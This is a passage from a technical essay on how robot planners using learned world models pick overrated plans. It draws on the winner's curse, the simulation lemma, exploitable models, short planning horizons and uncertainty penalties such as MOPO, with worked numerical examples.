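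Suppose that 10,000 plans, all worth zero, fall into 100 groups of 100. Plans in the same group have the same error, and the errors of different groups are independent. The effective number of options is then 100, in the sense that the expected disappointment is 2.5σ, the same as for 100 independent options, rather than the 3.9σ expected for 10,000. Adding another hundred plans to every group would not change the disappointment, while doubling the number of groups would raise it to 2.7σ. Russo and Zou's measure of how much the choice depends on the noise gives the same effective number, because the noise determines which group the chosen plan comes from but not which plan is chosen within that group.

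This structure would not be visible in the average correlation. Two plans picked at random belong to the same group only 1% of the time, so the average correlation is 0.01. The formula then gives 3.8σ, almost as if all 10,000 errors were independent. The result depends on how many separately wrong regions the search can reach, which can't be determined from the number of plans or the average correlation. The 9,000 sequences that LeWM scores for one plan include many slight variations on earlier ones, so their effective number may be much smaller. Measuring it would require knowing how the errors vary from plan to plan.

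Local correlation lowers the disappointment from a complete search, but it makes the overrated plans much easier to find. If the 10,000 errors were independent, a first batch of 300 random plans would include the most overrated plan only 3% of the time. With 100 groups, the batch would include at least one plan from the most overrated group 95% of the time. If CEM sampled around an isolated overrated plan, the neighbours would get ordinary scores and the search would tend to move elsewhere. In an overrated group, the neighbours also score well, so the search stays there. The artificial case of the 100 numbers has a similar structure. Plans that differ little have nearly the same error, so the search can move towards more overrated plans in small steps.

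Scoring each plan by the average estimate of its neighbours would guard against overestimation if their errors were independent. The average of 100 estimates would then have an error of only 0.1σ, and choosing the group with the best average would overestimate it by 0.25σ. If the group shares one error, the average is as wrong as any single estimate, and the overestimate stays at 2.5σ. Even with a correlation of 0.9 within the group, averaging 100 estimates reduces the typical error by just 5%. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes the same limit for a decision maker who consults several human experts, since each further opinion adds less when the experts' judgements are more correlated. MPPI's weighted average of action sequences also offers no protection if all the heavily weighted sequences lie in the same overrated region.

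### Noise that repetition removes and error that it does not

A firm that doubts an estimate can commission another study. If k studies use fresh data and have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the error of their average has standard deviation σ/√k, so averaging four studies halves it. A wrong assumption that all the studies share adds the same error to each, and averaging does not remove it.

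A trained model differs because its error is part of a fixed function. Many world models always return the same prediction for the same state and plan, so repeating the query does not reduce the error. Other models draw their predictions at random to represent chance events. Averaging many draws reduces the scatter between them, but the model's average prediction may still be wrong.

A trained model's error is therefore random in a different sense from a measurement error. Before training, nobody could say which plans the model would overrate, and different data might have led it to overrate others. The expected disappointment is an average over all the models that training could have produced, but the robot uses only one of them. When it returns to the same situation, it chooses the same overrated plan again, whereas a firm that re-estimated its projects from scratch would overrate different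 ones each time.

Searching further with the same model doesn't count as repetition either. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, tested this with versions of LeWM that they had trained further on PushT. Single models solved 89.6% of the tasks with the usual 300 samples per round of CEM, and 89.3% with 900. The extra samples brought no reliable improvement, which fits the idea that a larger search mostly reaches more plans with the same fixed errors. Combining several separately trained models did raise success, but this can cancel only the errors that the models don't share.

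### How much of a world model's error is shared

To interpret the evidence on real models, we also need to distinguish errors in the predicted states from errors in the scores, which measure how far those states are from the goal. An error that is the same for all predicted states can change their scores by different amounts. Suppose one plan would leave a block 1 cm to the left of the goal, another would leave it 2 cm to the right, and the model predicts every outcome 3 cm too far to the left. The predicted distances are 4 cm and 1 cm, so the planner picks the worse plan. If the outcomes were instead 30 cm and 35 cm to the right, the same error would shorten both distances by 3 cm and leave their order unchanged. Lu and colleagues explain geometrically that an error common to all predictions has the effect of moving the goal. Such an error can reorder plans only when it is comparable in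 size to their distance from the goal.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured how large the common part is. They ran 300 different action sequences from the same starting state in a simulator and compared the predicted end states with the real ones. They then split the prediction error into the common part, which is the average over the 300 sequences, and the remainder, which differs between sequences. Across four types of model and four tasks, the common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations.

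The common part of the error usually harms the choice less than the sequence-specific part, but it can still do harm. Min and colleagues compared the two by using the real outcomes to repair one part at a time. In six of the 16 combinations, repairing only the sequence-specific part gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than repairing only the common part, although it left more total error. Repairing the common part did not reliably give better decisions by either measure in any combination. In a separate experiment with LeWM, however, the simulator carried out the average of the best-ranked sequences, and repairing the common part helped more on two tasks, PushT and Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target). The experiments differed in several ways, and Min and colleagues could not isolate the reason for the opposite result.

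Lu and colleagues examined errors in the scores directly and found that, before any further training, a constant shared by all candidates in a given state accounted for between 35% and 83% of the variance in these errors. This constant is shared error in the strict sense, and it cannot affect the planner's choice. Using these percentages as ρ in the formula gives an expected disappointment between 19% and 59% lower than with independent errors of the same total size. The calculation is rough because it assumes normal errors, equally good plans and no local correlation among the remaining errors.

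### Better predictions without better choices

Since so much of the error is shared, training can make predictions more accurate without improving the choice. Lu and colleagues tested this with released versions of LeWM on four tasks and of DINO-WM on two. They continued training each of the six in three ways, and used three random seeds for each of the 18 configurations. To compare every model on the same candidates, they took 128 action sequences from the end of a CEM search for each starting state, executed all of them in the simulator, and recorded how close each came to the goal. Because the candidates were fixed, a better result could only come from a better choice among them.

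On the development states, prediction error fell in all 18 configurations, by up to 23%, but selection improved significantly in only 7. The contrast was sharpest between DINO-WM on PushT and LeWM on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. For each, one training method lowered prediction error by 23%. Lu and colleagues judged the choices by the gap between the plan the original model picked and the plan it would have picked using real outcomes instead of its predictions. On separate test states, training closed 57% of this gap for PushT and 8% for Cube, which was too small to distinguish from no change. During development, training had changed 80% of the model's choices on Cube, but only 13% got better and 16% got worse, while the rest made no difference.

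Lu and colleagues therefore propose a measure of the error that can change the choice, which they call the decision-relevant residual. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the winner, so they first shift and scale the model's scores to match the scores of the real outcomes as closely as possible. The residual is the error that remains, relative to the spread of the real scores. If r is the correlation between predicted and real scores within one state, the residual equals √(1 − r²) when r is positive, and 1 otherwise. A correlation of 0.9 gives a residual of 0.44, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.87.

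They also prove a guarantee with a worst-case version of the measure, which uses the largest remaining error among the candidates. The chosen plan's real score can fall short of the best available by at most twice that error. If the best plan leads the second best by more than this, the planner is certain to choose it. The guarantee is weakest when plans are nearly tied, and a search that concentrates on the best-scored plans produces many near-ties. It also concerns distance in the model's description of the world, which may not match success at the task.

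The residual explained the training results better than total prediction error did. Across the 18 configurations, the reduction in the residual on development states had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices on test states, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in squared prediction error. (A value of 1 would mean that both put the configurations in the same order.) In the example of equal 23% reductions, the residual fell by 19% on PushT and by 3% on Cube. The 18 configurations come from only six starting models, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.61 is uncertain. The measure that Lu and colleagues had registered in advance was simpler. It was the share of candidate pairs that a model puts in the right order, and changes in it had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the improvement in choices.

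Min and colleagues describe another way for the error to fall without a better ranking. Consider only the differences between the outcomes of candidate plans. Let g be the size of the predicted differences relative to the real ones, and let c measure how well their directions agree, from 1 for complete agreement to 0 for none. The squared error in the differences, relative to their real size squared, is

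(1 − c²) + (g − c)².

With c = 0.5, a model that predicts differences of the right size (g = 1) has an error of 1. Halving all the predicted differences lowers the error to 0.75 without adding any information about which plan leads where. Training on squared error favors this shrinking whenever a model cannot predict the direction reliably.

The two studies' results are harder to reconcile on Cube. Min and colleagues found that even a model's encodings of the real outcomes gave almost no useful ranking of the candidates, which would mean that better predictions could not help. Lu and colleagues found that bad predictions caused more wrong choices than a bad score did in every combination of model and task. Min and colleagues judged the ranking of 300 candidates, while Lu and colleagues judged the single plan chosen from 128, which may explain part of the disagreement.

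### Errors about things that do not matter

Some prediction errors do not affect the value of any plan. If a model mispredicts the colour of a lamp that has nothing to do with the task, its prediction error increases, but a score that depends only on reaching the goal stays the same. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small world in which they could control such errors exactly. A character on a grid of 64 squares has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe each state, six matter to the task, such as the positions of the character and the key. The other six describe irrelevant things, such as a randomly moving object.

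Wang, Fan and Huang took a perfect model of this world and added random noise to its predictions, varying the amounts in the relevant and irrelevant numbers. Two of the noisy models had total errors within 1% of each other. The one with noise only in irrelevant numbers reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as the perfect model. The other, with most of its noise in relevant numbers, reached it 37% of the time. Across 55 models, including seven that had learned from data, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant numbers.

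The size of the effect depends heavily on the design. The planner looked up the exact value of each predicted state and ignored the irrelevant numbers, so errors in them could do no harm. It also rounded positions to the nearest square, so small errors in relevant numbers had no effect until they were large enough to put the character on the wrong square, and then success fell steeply. New noise was added at every simulated step, and the planner used one random draw for each plan. Averaging several draws would have removed some of that noise. The learned models had errors that are harder to remove this way. Some models were consistently wrong about rare events that decided whether a plan worked, and such events contribute little to an average error.

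Which errors are relevant depends on the task. When Wang, Fan and Huang changed the goal so that a previously irrelevant colour determined where the character had to go, the ranking of their models reversed even though total error was the same. They could compute relevance exactly because they had solved their small world completely, but an attempt to estimate it from a learned model did not work. Measuring plan-specific error is also hard outside a simulator. Lu and colleagues had to carry out 128 plans from exactly the same starting state, but a physical robot changes the state when it carries out the first one.

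## Plans valued step by step: reversed rankings and growing error

An analyst usually values a project as a whole, for instance from what similar projects have earned. But a plan's value comes from a chain of predictions, each based on the one before, so an error in the first step becomes part of the input to the second. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) describe how small one-step errors can grow this way until the long-range prediction is useless.

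How fast prediction errors grow depends on what is being predicted. Suppose a model's prediction of where a robot's hand will be gains 1 mm of new error at every step. If the surroundings shrink the existing error by a fifth per step, as a groove that guides the hand might, the total error never exceeds 5 mm. If they leave it unchanged, the total is 2 cm after 20 steps. If they enlarge it by a fifth per step, as happens when a pole tips over, the total is 19 cm after 20 steps.

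### The simulation lemma

The planner needs a value, not a position, and a single wrong prediction can affect all the rewards that come after it. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, limits the resulting error. Let every step bring a reward between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts with weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The weights of all steps add up to h = 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon and is also the highest value that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can have. Let δ be the one-step error, meaning the largest share of probability that the model gives to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If the model knows the rewards, then for every policy

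|predicted value − true value| ≤ δ × h × (h − 1).

At each step, the model has a chance of up to δ of departing from reality. This can happen at about h steps, where h is the horizon, and each departure can make the predicted rewards wrong for about h later steps. The limit on the error in a plan's value therefore grows with the square of the horizon. As a share of the highest possible value, it grows in proportion to the horizon.

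Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this limit is too high for long horizons, because it lets the same probability go wrong over and over. They track how much the predicted and real distributions of states still overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps, and replace the limit with

δ × h × (h − 1) / (1 + δ × (h − 1)).

The table compares the two for a one-step error of 1%.

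| Effective horizon, and highest possible value | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit | The latter as a share of the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 50 | 24.5 | 16.4 | 33% |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

No lower limit is possible without further assumptions. Suppose a robot earns one point for each step it stays on a narrow beam. At each step it has a 1% chance of slipping off, and it cannot climb back. The model predicts that the robot never slips, so it is right about the next step 99% of the time. With an effective horizon of 100, the model values staying on the beam at 100 points, but the true value is 50.

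The lemma also limits the loss from a wrong choice. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that looks best in the model is worse than the truly best one by at most twice the largest error in value. In the first row of the table, the planner can lose at most 2 points out of 11. In the third row, the bound guarantees little, since it allows a loss of up to 99.5 points out of 100.

### Average accuracy and accuracy along the plan

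The δ in the lemma is a maximum over all states and actions, including unrecorded ones, but training reduces the average error over recorded data. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives a version of the lemma that uses an average, but over the states and actions that the evaluated policy would encounter. If the policy encounters each state-action pair at most C times as often as it occurs in the data, its average one-step error is at most C times the average error on the data.

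C can be very large. Suppose 1% of the recorded steps were near the edge of a table, where the model is wrong half the time, and the model is perfect everywhere else. Its average error on the data is 0.5%. For a plan that stays near the edge, the error is 50%, a hundred times as much. If those errors make such a plan look better than it is, the planner will tend to pick it. *Back on Track* (2026), which uses a world model to improve a robot's existing policy, describes the same danger and samples candidate plans close to the actions the policy would have taken. This keeps C lower and reduces model exploitation without eliminating it, but it also keeps the planner from finding plans that are very different from the old behaviour.

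Many robot models predict a single next state and are trained on its distance from the real one. If such a model misses by a millimetre, it has given all its probability to a wrong state, so δ is 1 and the lemma guarantees nothing. Jiang therefore doubts the usual explanation that learned models do badly over long horizons because their errors accumulate. In theory, these errors accumulate no faster than those of many model-free methods. Jiang suggests that the one-step error is often the wrong kind of error. A small distance error leads to a small value error only if nearby states have similar values. That holds for a hand moving through empty space, but not for a cup standing a millimetre from the edge of a table.

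Measurements in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) support these doubts. When a world model predicted the results of recorded actions, its error after one planner step was 7% of the error from predicting no movement at all. After 15 steps the figure was 19%, with no sudden collapse on the way. The actions were recorded, though, so C was about 1, and the results of a planner's own choices may be harder to predict.

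Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of LeWM on a simple task in which a point must move through two rooms joined by a door. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. For goals 25 frames away, the more accurate versions reached more goals (94%, 84% and 78%). For goals 100 frames away, the least accurate version reached 80% when given enough time, and the other two reached 26% and 14%. One-step accuracy was therefore a poor guide to long-range planning here, although each version came from a single training run and Singh warns that other results from the same project vanished when the model changed.

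### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

The simulation lemma concerns the size of errors, while *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* deals with reversed rankings. In its terms, a model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

true value of A > true value of B, and predicted value of B > predicted value of A.

The main theorem is that an imperfect model almost always reverses the order of some pair of policies if the set of policies contains an open set. This means the set includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with every policy whose probabilities differ from it only slightly. The two exceptions are trivial models and models equivalent to reality. A model is trivial if all policies in the set have the same value in the model or in reality, so there is no order to reverse. A model is equivalent to reality if it ranks all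 policies correctly, even if its values are wrong.

The proof uses the fact that value changes smoothly with a policy's probabilities. At any policy, the true value and the predicted value each have a direction of change in the probabilities that raises them fastest. If these directions differ, some change raises one value and lowers the other, and taking a small step each way along it gives two policies whose predicted ranking is the reverse of their true ranking. If the directions agree throughout the open set, then by the mathematical form of the value function they must agree for all policies, and the model is equivalent to reality.

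The result still holds when the planner is restricted to good policies, because the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one contains an open set. The set of all nearly deterministic policies also contains an open set.

For rewards, a finite list of policies is safer than a set that contains an open set. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost any finite list and any true reward, there is a different reward that ranks the list without reversing any pair. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. The ranking has to change at some point, and when it first does, two policies are tied but none have swapped places. The argument does not carry over to transition models (the part of a world model that predicts the next state), because they consist of probabilities and have no opposite.

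*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the matching guarantee, with two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns the reward in both states, one earns it only in the first state, and one earns it in neither. Every transition model ranks them in that order, so there is no safe model that ranks them differently. This disproves a general guarantee, but a planner would choose correctly here with any model. Nobody knows which finite lists of policies allow an imperfect model that ranks them differently without reversing any pair.

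### How far ahead a model is safe

Small reversals may not matter. The same work therefore calls a model ε-exploitable only if the two policies differ by more than ε in reality and by more than ε the other way in the model. For such a reversal, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. The simulation lemma rules this out if the horizon is short enough. Solving Lobel and Parr's limit for the horizon at which it equals ε gives the safe horizon

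H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a one-step error of δ = 0.01 and a tolerated reversal of ε = 1, the term under the root is 0 + 400, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. No reversal of more than one point can occur if the effective horizon is 11 steps or fewer. A rougher rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10.

Better models extend this horizon slowly. With ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. Cutting the one-step error to a quarter therefore extends the safe horizon only from 11 to 21 steps, and a horizon of 101 steps requires an error of one in 10,000. The horizon grows slowly partly because the tolerance stays at one point while the values at stake increase. If the tolerance is a fixed share of the highest possible value, halving the error roughly doubles the safe horizon.

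The formula is exact in the worst case. Suppose a robot earns one point for each step it spends in its starting state. One action keeps it there, and the other has a 1% chance per step of moving it to a state without rewards. If the model swaps the two actions and the effective horizon is 11, it assigns a value of 11 to the risky action and 10 to the safe one, the reverse of their true values. The planner then picks the risky action, which earns 10 on average instead of the predicted 11.

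### What a reversed pair implies for a planner

The theorem shows much less about how harmful these reversals are. It applies even to a model with a one-step error of one in a billion. The proof constructs its pair of policies from an arbitrarily small step, so the guaranteed reversal may be too small to notice. A planner also uses only the top of the ranking, so a reversal between two policies it rejects does no harm. A model can reverse many pairs and still rank the best policy first.

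Actual reversals can be far below the limit, and a larger one-step error does not always mean a larger reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives two examples with three states, an effective horizon of 10 and policies that differ in a single probability. The largest reversal is 0.66 points in the example where δ is 0.81, but 4.35 points in the one where δ is 0.64. The worst-case limits are 8.79 and 8.52, respectively, so they don't help identify which model is more dangerous.

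The results also assume finitely many states and actions, while most of the planners described earlier choose among continuous movements. In that finite setting, the theorem rules out a training method that leaves a model's rankings imperfect but free of reversals. Reducing the harm then means making reversals smaller, or making the planner less likely to pick a policy that is ranked too high because of one.

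### Planning less far ahead

One way to do this is to have the planner look less far ahead than the task requires. A firm could also ignore a project's distant revenues, but it would still commit itself to the whole project. A robot that replans after each action can wait to decide on later steps until they are near.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained why a shorter planning horizon can improve decisions even when computing time is unlimited. They compared a planner with a long horizon to a very flexible curve that fits the noise in its data. Such a planner can choose among many policies, some of which look good only because of noise. If only the immediate reward counts and the rewards are known, one policy can be best under every transition model. As the horizon grows, more policies become best under some transition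 model. With ten states and two actions, their number can rise from 1 to at least 256. Shortening the horizon therefore has somewhat the same effect as shortening the list of options.

Their limit on the loss has two parts. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is

(true horizon − planning horizon) + 2 × (planning horizon)² × √(ln(2SAN/p) / 2n),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that can be best at the planning horizon, n is how often the data contain each action in each state, and p is the probability that the limit fails. The first part is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and it falls as the planning horizon grows. The second part comes from errors in the model. It rises with the planning horizon and shrinks with more data.

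The limit is too loose to be useful as a number. For ten states, two actions, a true horizon of 100 and 1,000 observations of each action in each state, it is lowest at a planning horizon of three or four steps, and even there it is about 98 points out of 100. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues provide better evidence. They generated 1,000 random environments of this size, learned models from 5 to 50 short recordings and planned with various discount factors. The loss was typically U-shaped, lowest at an intermediate horizon. On average, the best discount factor was below 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps in a task with a horizon of 100, and it rose with the amount of data. To choose the horizon without knowing the true environment, they learned one model from part of the data, planned with it, and scored the result in a model learned from the rest. This method did nearly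 as well as the best fixed horizon for each amount of data.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, named the problem "planner overfitting", which occurs when a planner fits its behaviour to the errors of its model. They repeated the result on horizons and showed that other restrictions on the planner have the same effect. One was to make the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to the model's mistakes. In the random environments, an intermediate amount of noise worked best, and less noise was needed with more data.

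The other restriction was to use a simpler policy. Arumugam and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land gently. They learned a model from 40,000 recorded episodes and trained policies inside it, using neural networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks scored better in the model, but beyond about 250 units, their scores in the real simulator fell.

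### The cost of a short horizon

A planner with a short horizon misses rewards that take time to reach. Suppose a robot can collect 1 point now or 10 points in 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth 8.2 points now. With a discount factor of 0.8, which gives an effective horizon of 5 steps, it is worth only 0.1 points, so the robot takes the single point. Planning again after each action does not help, because the planner makes the same comparison each time.

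Planning only a few steps ahead can lower success in current world models. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a planner that never checked the real outcome succeeded in 23% of episodes when it predicted five steps ahead and in 36% when it predicted thirty. Letting the five-step planner observe the result of every action raised its success only to 30%, because it still compared a short predicted path with a distant goal. Predicting further ahead helped more than the added prediction error hurt, although it took six times as much computing.

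Other planners do best with plans of intermediate length. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a test that varied only plan length. On all four tasks, the best length was between 6 and 14 steps. With 20 steps, the return on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than with the usual 6. Growing model error may not be the whole reason, since longer plans are harder to search and the planner drew the same number of samples for them. Younger found that every planner touched hazards less often with longer plans, but trained a separate model for each length, so the improvement may have come from the models.

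Many planners add a learned estimate of the value of everything that happens after the last predicted step. A shorter horizon then makes the planner depend less on the model and more on this final estimate, which has errors of its own. With a discount factor of 0.99, a final estimate that is 10 points too high adds 9.5 points to the value of a 5-step plan, but only 1.3 points to that of a 200-step plan. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) concerns policies trained on predicted experience. In that setting, short predictions often end in states on which the final estimate was not directly trained, so the paper's method uses long predictions and stops them when the model becomes too uncertain. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also varies the horizon, using a learned estimate of how much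 error accumulates from each state.

Asadi and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the result of a whole action sequence at once, which makes valuing a plan more like valuing a project. Such a model does not feed its own errors back into its input, and in their tests it led to better choices of action than the one-step model. But Jiang proves that a model trained only to predict the rewards of recorded action sequences may need exponentially more data as the sequences get longer, even if every individual state and action is common in the recordings. For example, if a robot picks between two actions at random, a particular sequence of 20 turns up about once in a million attempts. A step-by-step model can value that sequence even if it was never recorded, as long as its individual steps were.

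## Rival bidders, bid shading and penalties for uncertain plans

Bidders protect themselves against the winner's curse by bidding below their estimates, which economists call bid shading. For simple auctions, economists can calculate exactly how much a bidder should subtract and explain why, but most of the reasons do not apply to a planner.

### What a bidder learns by winning

In the standard example, an item is worth the same amount v to each of n bidders. Each bidder receives a private signal, a number drawn uniformly at random between v − ε and v + ε. If ε is $12, a bidder with a signal of $100 knows the item is worth between $88 and $112. If all values seemed equally likely beforehand, the bidder's best guess is $100.

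When all bidders follow the same strategy, the one with the highest signal wins. The highest of n numbers drawn evenly from a range lies, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way up. The range here starts at v − ε and is 2ε wide, so the highest signal averages

v − ε + 2ε × n/(n + 1) = v + ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The winner's expected overestimate is therefore ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), or $7.20 with four bidders and $9 with seven. A bidder can allow for this before the auction, because its bid has no effect unless it wins. If its signal is $100, it should estimate what the item is worth assuming that every rival has a lower signal. That estimate is $92.80 with three rivals and $91 with six.

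People find this difficult. Kagel describes experiments of this design in which inexperienced bidders lost an average of $2.57 per auction in their first nine auctions, when correct bidding would have earned them $1.90. About 41% of them went bankrupt. In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) found that bidders who had taken part before made an average profit of $4.32 in auctions with three or four bidders, but lost an average of $0.54 in auctions with six or seven. They bid more aggressively when there were more rivals, even though more rivals call for a larger correction for winning.

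### Why bidders subtract more than the correction

If everyone subtracted $7.20, the winner would only break even on average, so bidders can do better by bidding lower still. In an equilibrium, no bidder can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium bid that Kagel gives for this auction is the signal minus ε, plus a term that soon becomes negligible as signals rise above the lowest possible values. Bidders therefore subtract about $12 regardless of how many rivals they have. With four bidders, $7.20 of this corrects for winning and $4.80 is strategic. With seven, the two parts are $9 and $3.

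A calculation for four bidders confirms that subtracting $12 is right. A bidder that subtracts $1 more than the others saves $1 in the quarter of auctions it wins, a gain of 25 cents per auction. But it also loses about one auction in 24 to a close rival, and it would have made an average of $6 in those, so the loss is also 25 cents per auction and cancels the gain. If all four subtracted only $7.20, the same change would still gain 25 cents but lose only 5.

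The total can change with the number of bidders. Thompson and Wright, in *Equilibrium Bidding Strategies in Common-Value Sealed-Bid Auctions*, derive the equilibrium for other kinds of error, assuming that each bidder subtracts a fixed amount from its signal. If the errors are normally distributed, three bidders should each subtract 1.51 standard deviations, of which 0.85 corrects for winning. With ten bidders, the total is 1.76, of which 1.54 corrects for winning. The rest is strategic, and it shrinks because a bidder with many rivals is more likely to lose the item by bidding low.

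### No rivals and no price

The correction for winning makes up for signals that the bidder cannot see. Suppose the bidder with a signal of $100 learned that the other three signals were $95, $90 and $84. The $100 signal means the item is worth at least $88, and the $84 signal means it is worth at most $96, so its expected value is $92. Subtracting another $7.20 for having the highest signal would be a mistake, because the $92 estimate already takes the rivals' signals into account.

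A planner sees the scores of all the plans it rejects, so it learns nothing new when one plan wins. Rejected plans also differ from rival bidders because bidders' signals are separate estimates of one item, while the plans' scores are one model's estimates of different plans. The rejected plans' scores can still help correct the winner's score by showing how widely scores vary, which shrinkage relies on.

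The strategic part of bid shading has no counterpart in planning. A bidder that lowers its bid by $1 and still wins pays $1 less, whereas a robot that lowers its forecast and carries out the same plan gets the same result. Nobody else reacts to the robot's forecasts, so there is no equilibrium to find.

Suppose a planner shades its estimates anyway and subtracts the same amount c from each one. For any two plans a and b,

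estimate(a) − c ≥ estimate(b) − c exactly when estimate(a) ≥ estimate(b).

The order of the plans stays the same, so the planner chooses the same plan. This holds for any c that is the same for all the plans compared, including one calculated from the number of plans or the robot's current state.

The discount c does not affect the search that leads to that choice either. CEM keeps the same best-scoring plans in each round, so it draws the next batch from the same distribution. In MPPI, each plan's weight is proportional to e^((score − c)/λ), which equals e^(score/λ) × e^(−c/λ). The second factor is the same for every plan and cancels when the planner scales the weights to add up to 1. A gradient planner follows the slope of the score, which does not change when a constant is subtracted.

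A uniform discount does not change the order of bidders in an auction either. If all four subtract $12, the same bidder wins, and shading helps that bidder only by lowering the price.

The discount must be the same amount for every plan, rather than a fixed amount per step. Suppose one plan takes 5 steps and has a predicted total of 8, while another takes 20 steps and has a predicted total of 12. Subtracting 0.5 per step leaves 5.5 and 2, so the planner switches to the shorter plan.

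### Thresholds and safety margins

A uniform discount can change what a robot does if the robot compares its best plan with an option the model has not scored. The earlier robot could stay where it was (worth 0) or carry out one of 30 plans worth −σ each, and it nearly always moved when the errors were independent. If it subtracts the expected disappointment of 2.04σ from its best plan's score before comparing that plan with staying, it moves only about 3% of the time.

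The right discount depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. When the correlation is 0.9, the expected disappointment is 0.65σ. If the robot subtracts that amount, it moves on about 15% of occasions instead of a little over a third. Most of the remaining moves come from models with a large shared error in the plans' favour, and an average correction cannot identify those models.

Too large a discount can make a robot reject a good plan. If one plan is worth 2σ and the other 29 are worth −3σ, noise hardly ever gives another plan the highest estimate, so the expected disappointment is close to zero. A robot that still subtracts 2.04σ would reject the good plan about half the time.

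All the planners Younger tested were too optimistic by nearly the same amount. Subtracting about 2.1 from their forecasts for 10-step plans would make the forecasts roughly right on average, which would help anyone deciding whether a task is worth starting, but it would not change any robot's choice of action.

A safety margin works in a similar way. If a robot must keep the risk of collision below 5%, its designer can reject every plan with a predicted risk above 3%, which is the same as adding two percentage points to each prediction. Rejecting these plans can change which one is chosen. But the planner still selects among the remaining plans, and a plan is more likely to remain if its risk was underestimated.

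### Penalties that differ between plans

A discount changes the ranking only if it is larger for some plans than for others. An uncertainty penalty subtracts more from plans whose predicted value is less certain. The earlier example had five good options with careful estimates and five bad ones with very noisy estimates. Taking the highest estimate led to a bad option about 90% of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation from each estimate lowers this to 40%, and subtracting two lowers it to about 6%.

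*MOPO* (2020), short for model-based offline policy optimization, applied the idea to policies trained in a learned model without any new experience. It replaces each predicted reward r with r − k × u, where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes MOReL, another method from 2020, which builds a pessimistic version of the model to discourage policies from leaving well-known regions.

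MOPO comes with a guarantee whose logic applies to any planner. Suppose that each plan's penalty is at least as large as the error in its predicted value. Then, for any alternative plan p,

true(chosen) ≥ predicted(chosen) − penalty(chosen)

≥ predicted(p) − penalty(p)

≥ true(p) − 2 × penalty(p).

The first and last steps use the assumption about penalties. The middle step holds because the chosen plan has the highest value after the penalty. If some plan is worth 50 and has a penalty of 3, the chosen plan is worth at least 44. This guarantee holds however hard the planner searches, even if it predicts some plans badly, as long as those plans have large enough penalties.

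Nobody has a way to calculate such penalties for a realistic world model. In practice, MOPO relies on rules of thumb, according to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024). The original version used the amount of randomness that its models predicted in the next state. This is different from uncertainty caused by missing data. A model may accurately predict how much a ball's bounce varies on a familiar floor, but predict the wrong bounce, with little randomness, on a floor that was not in its training data. Later versions usually estimate uncertainty from missing data by measuring how much predictions differ within an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task.

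The penalty's strength, k, also has to be right. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used a penalty of this kind to train policies for real robots. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the procedure for a simulated four-legged robot. Without the penalty, the policy earned more predicted reward but visited states where the model was less certain. A stronger penalty reduced both the predicted reward and the model's uncertainty in the states visited. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that excessive caution often keeps MOPO from matching an expert, even when the expert's own behaviour is in the training data.

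A penalty can also target errors that do not affect the choice. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) increased a model's training data from 25 to 400 episodes, which cut its squared prediction error to less than a third, but the planner earned the same reward. On that task, a penalty proportional to prediction error would have been much larger for the model trained on 25 episodes, although its plans worked just as well.

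### A certificate based on the training data

A model can be confident and wrong about situations it has never met, so its own uncertainty may be a poor basis for a penalty. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, therefore measure how often the training data contain the actions being compared. Their world model generates a video of what would follow from each action, and the planner scores the result. To test its choice against an alternative, they calculate a certificate:

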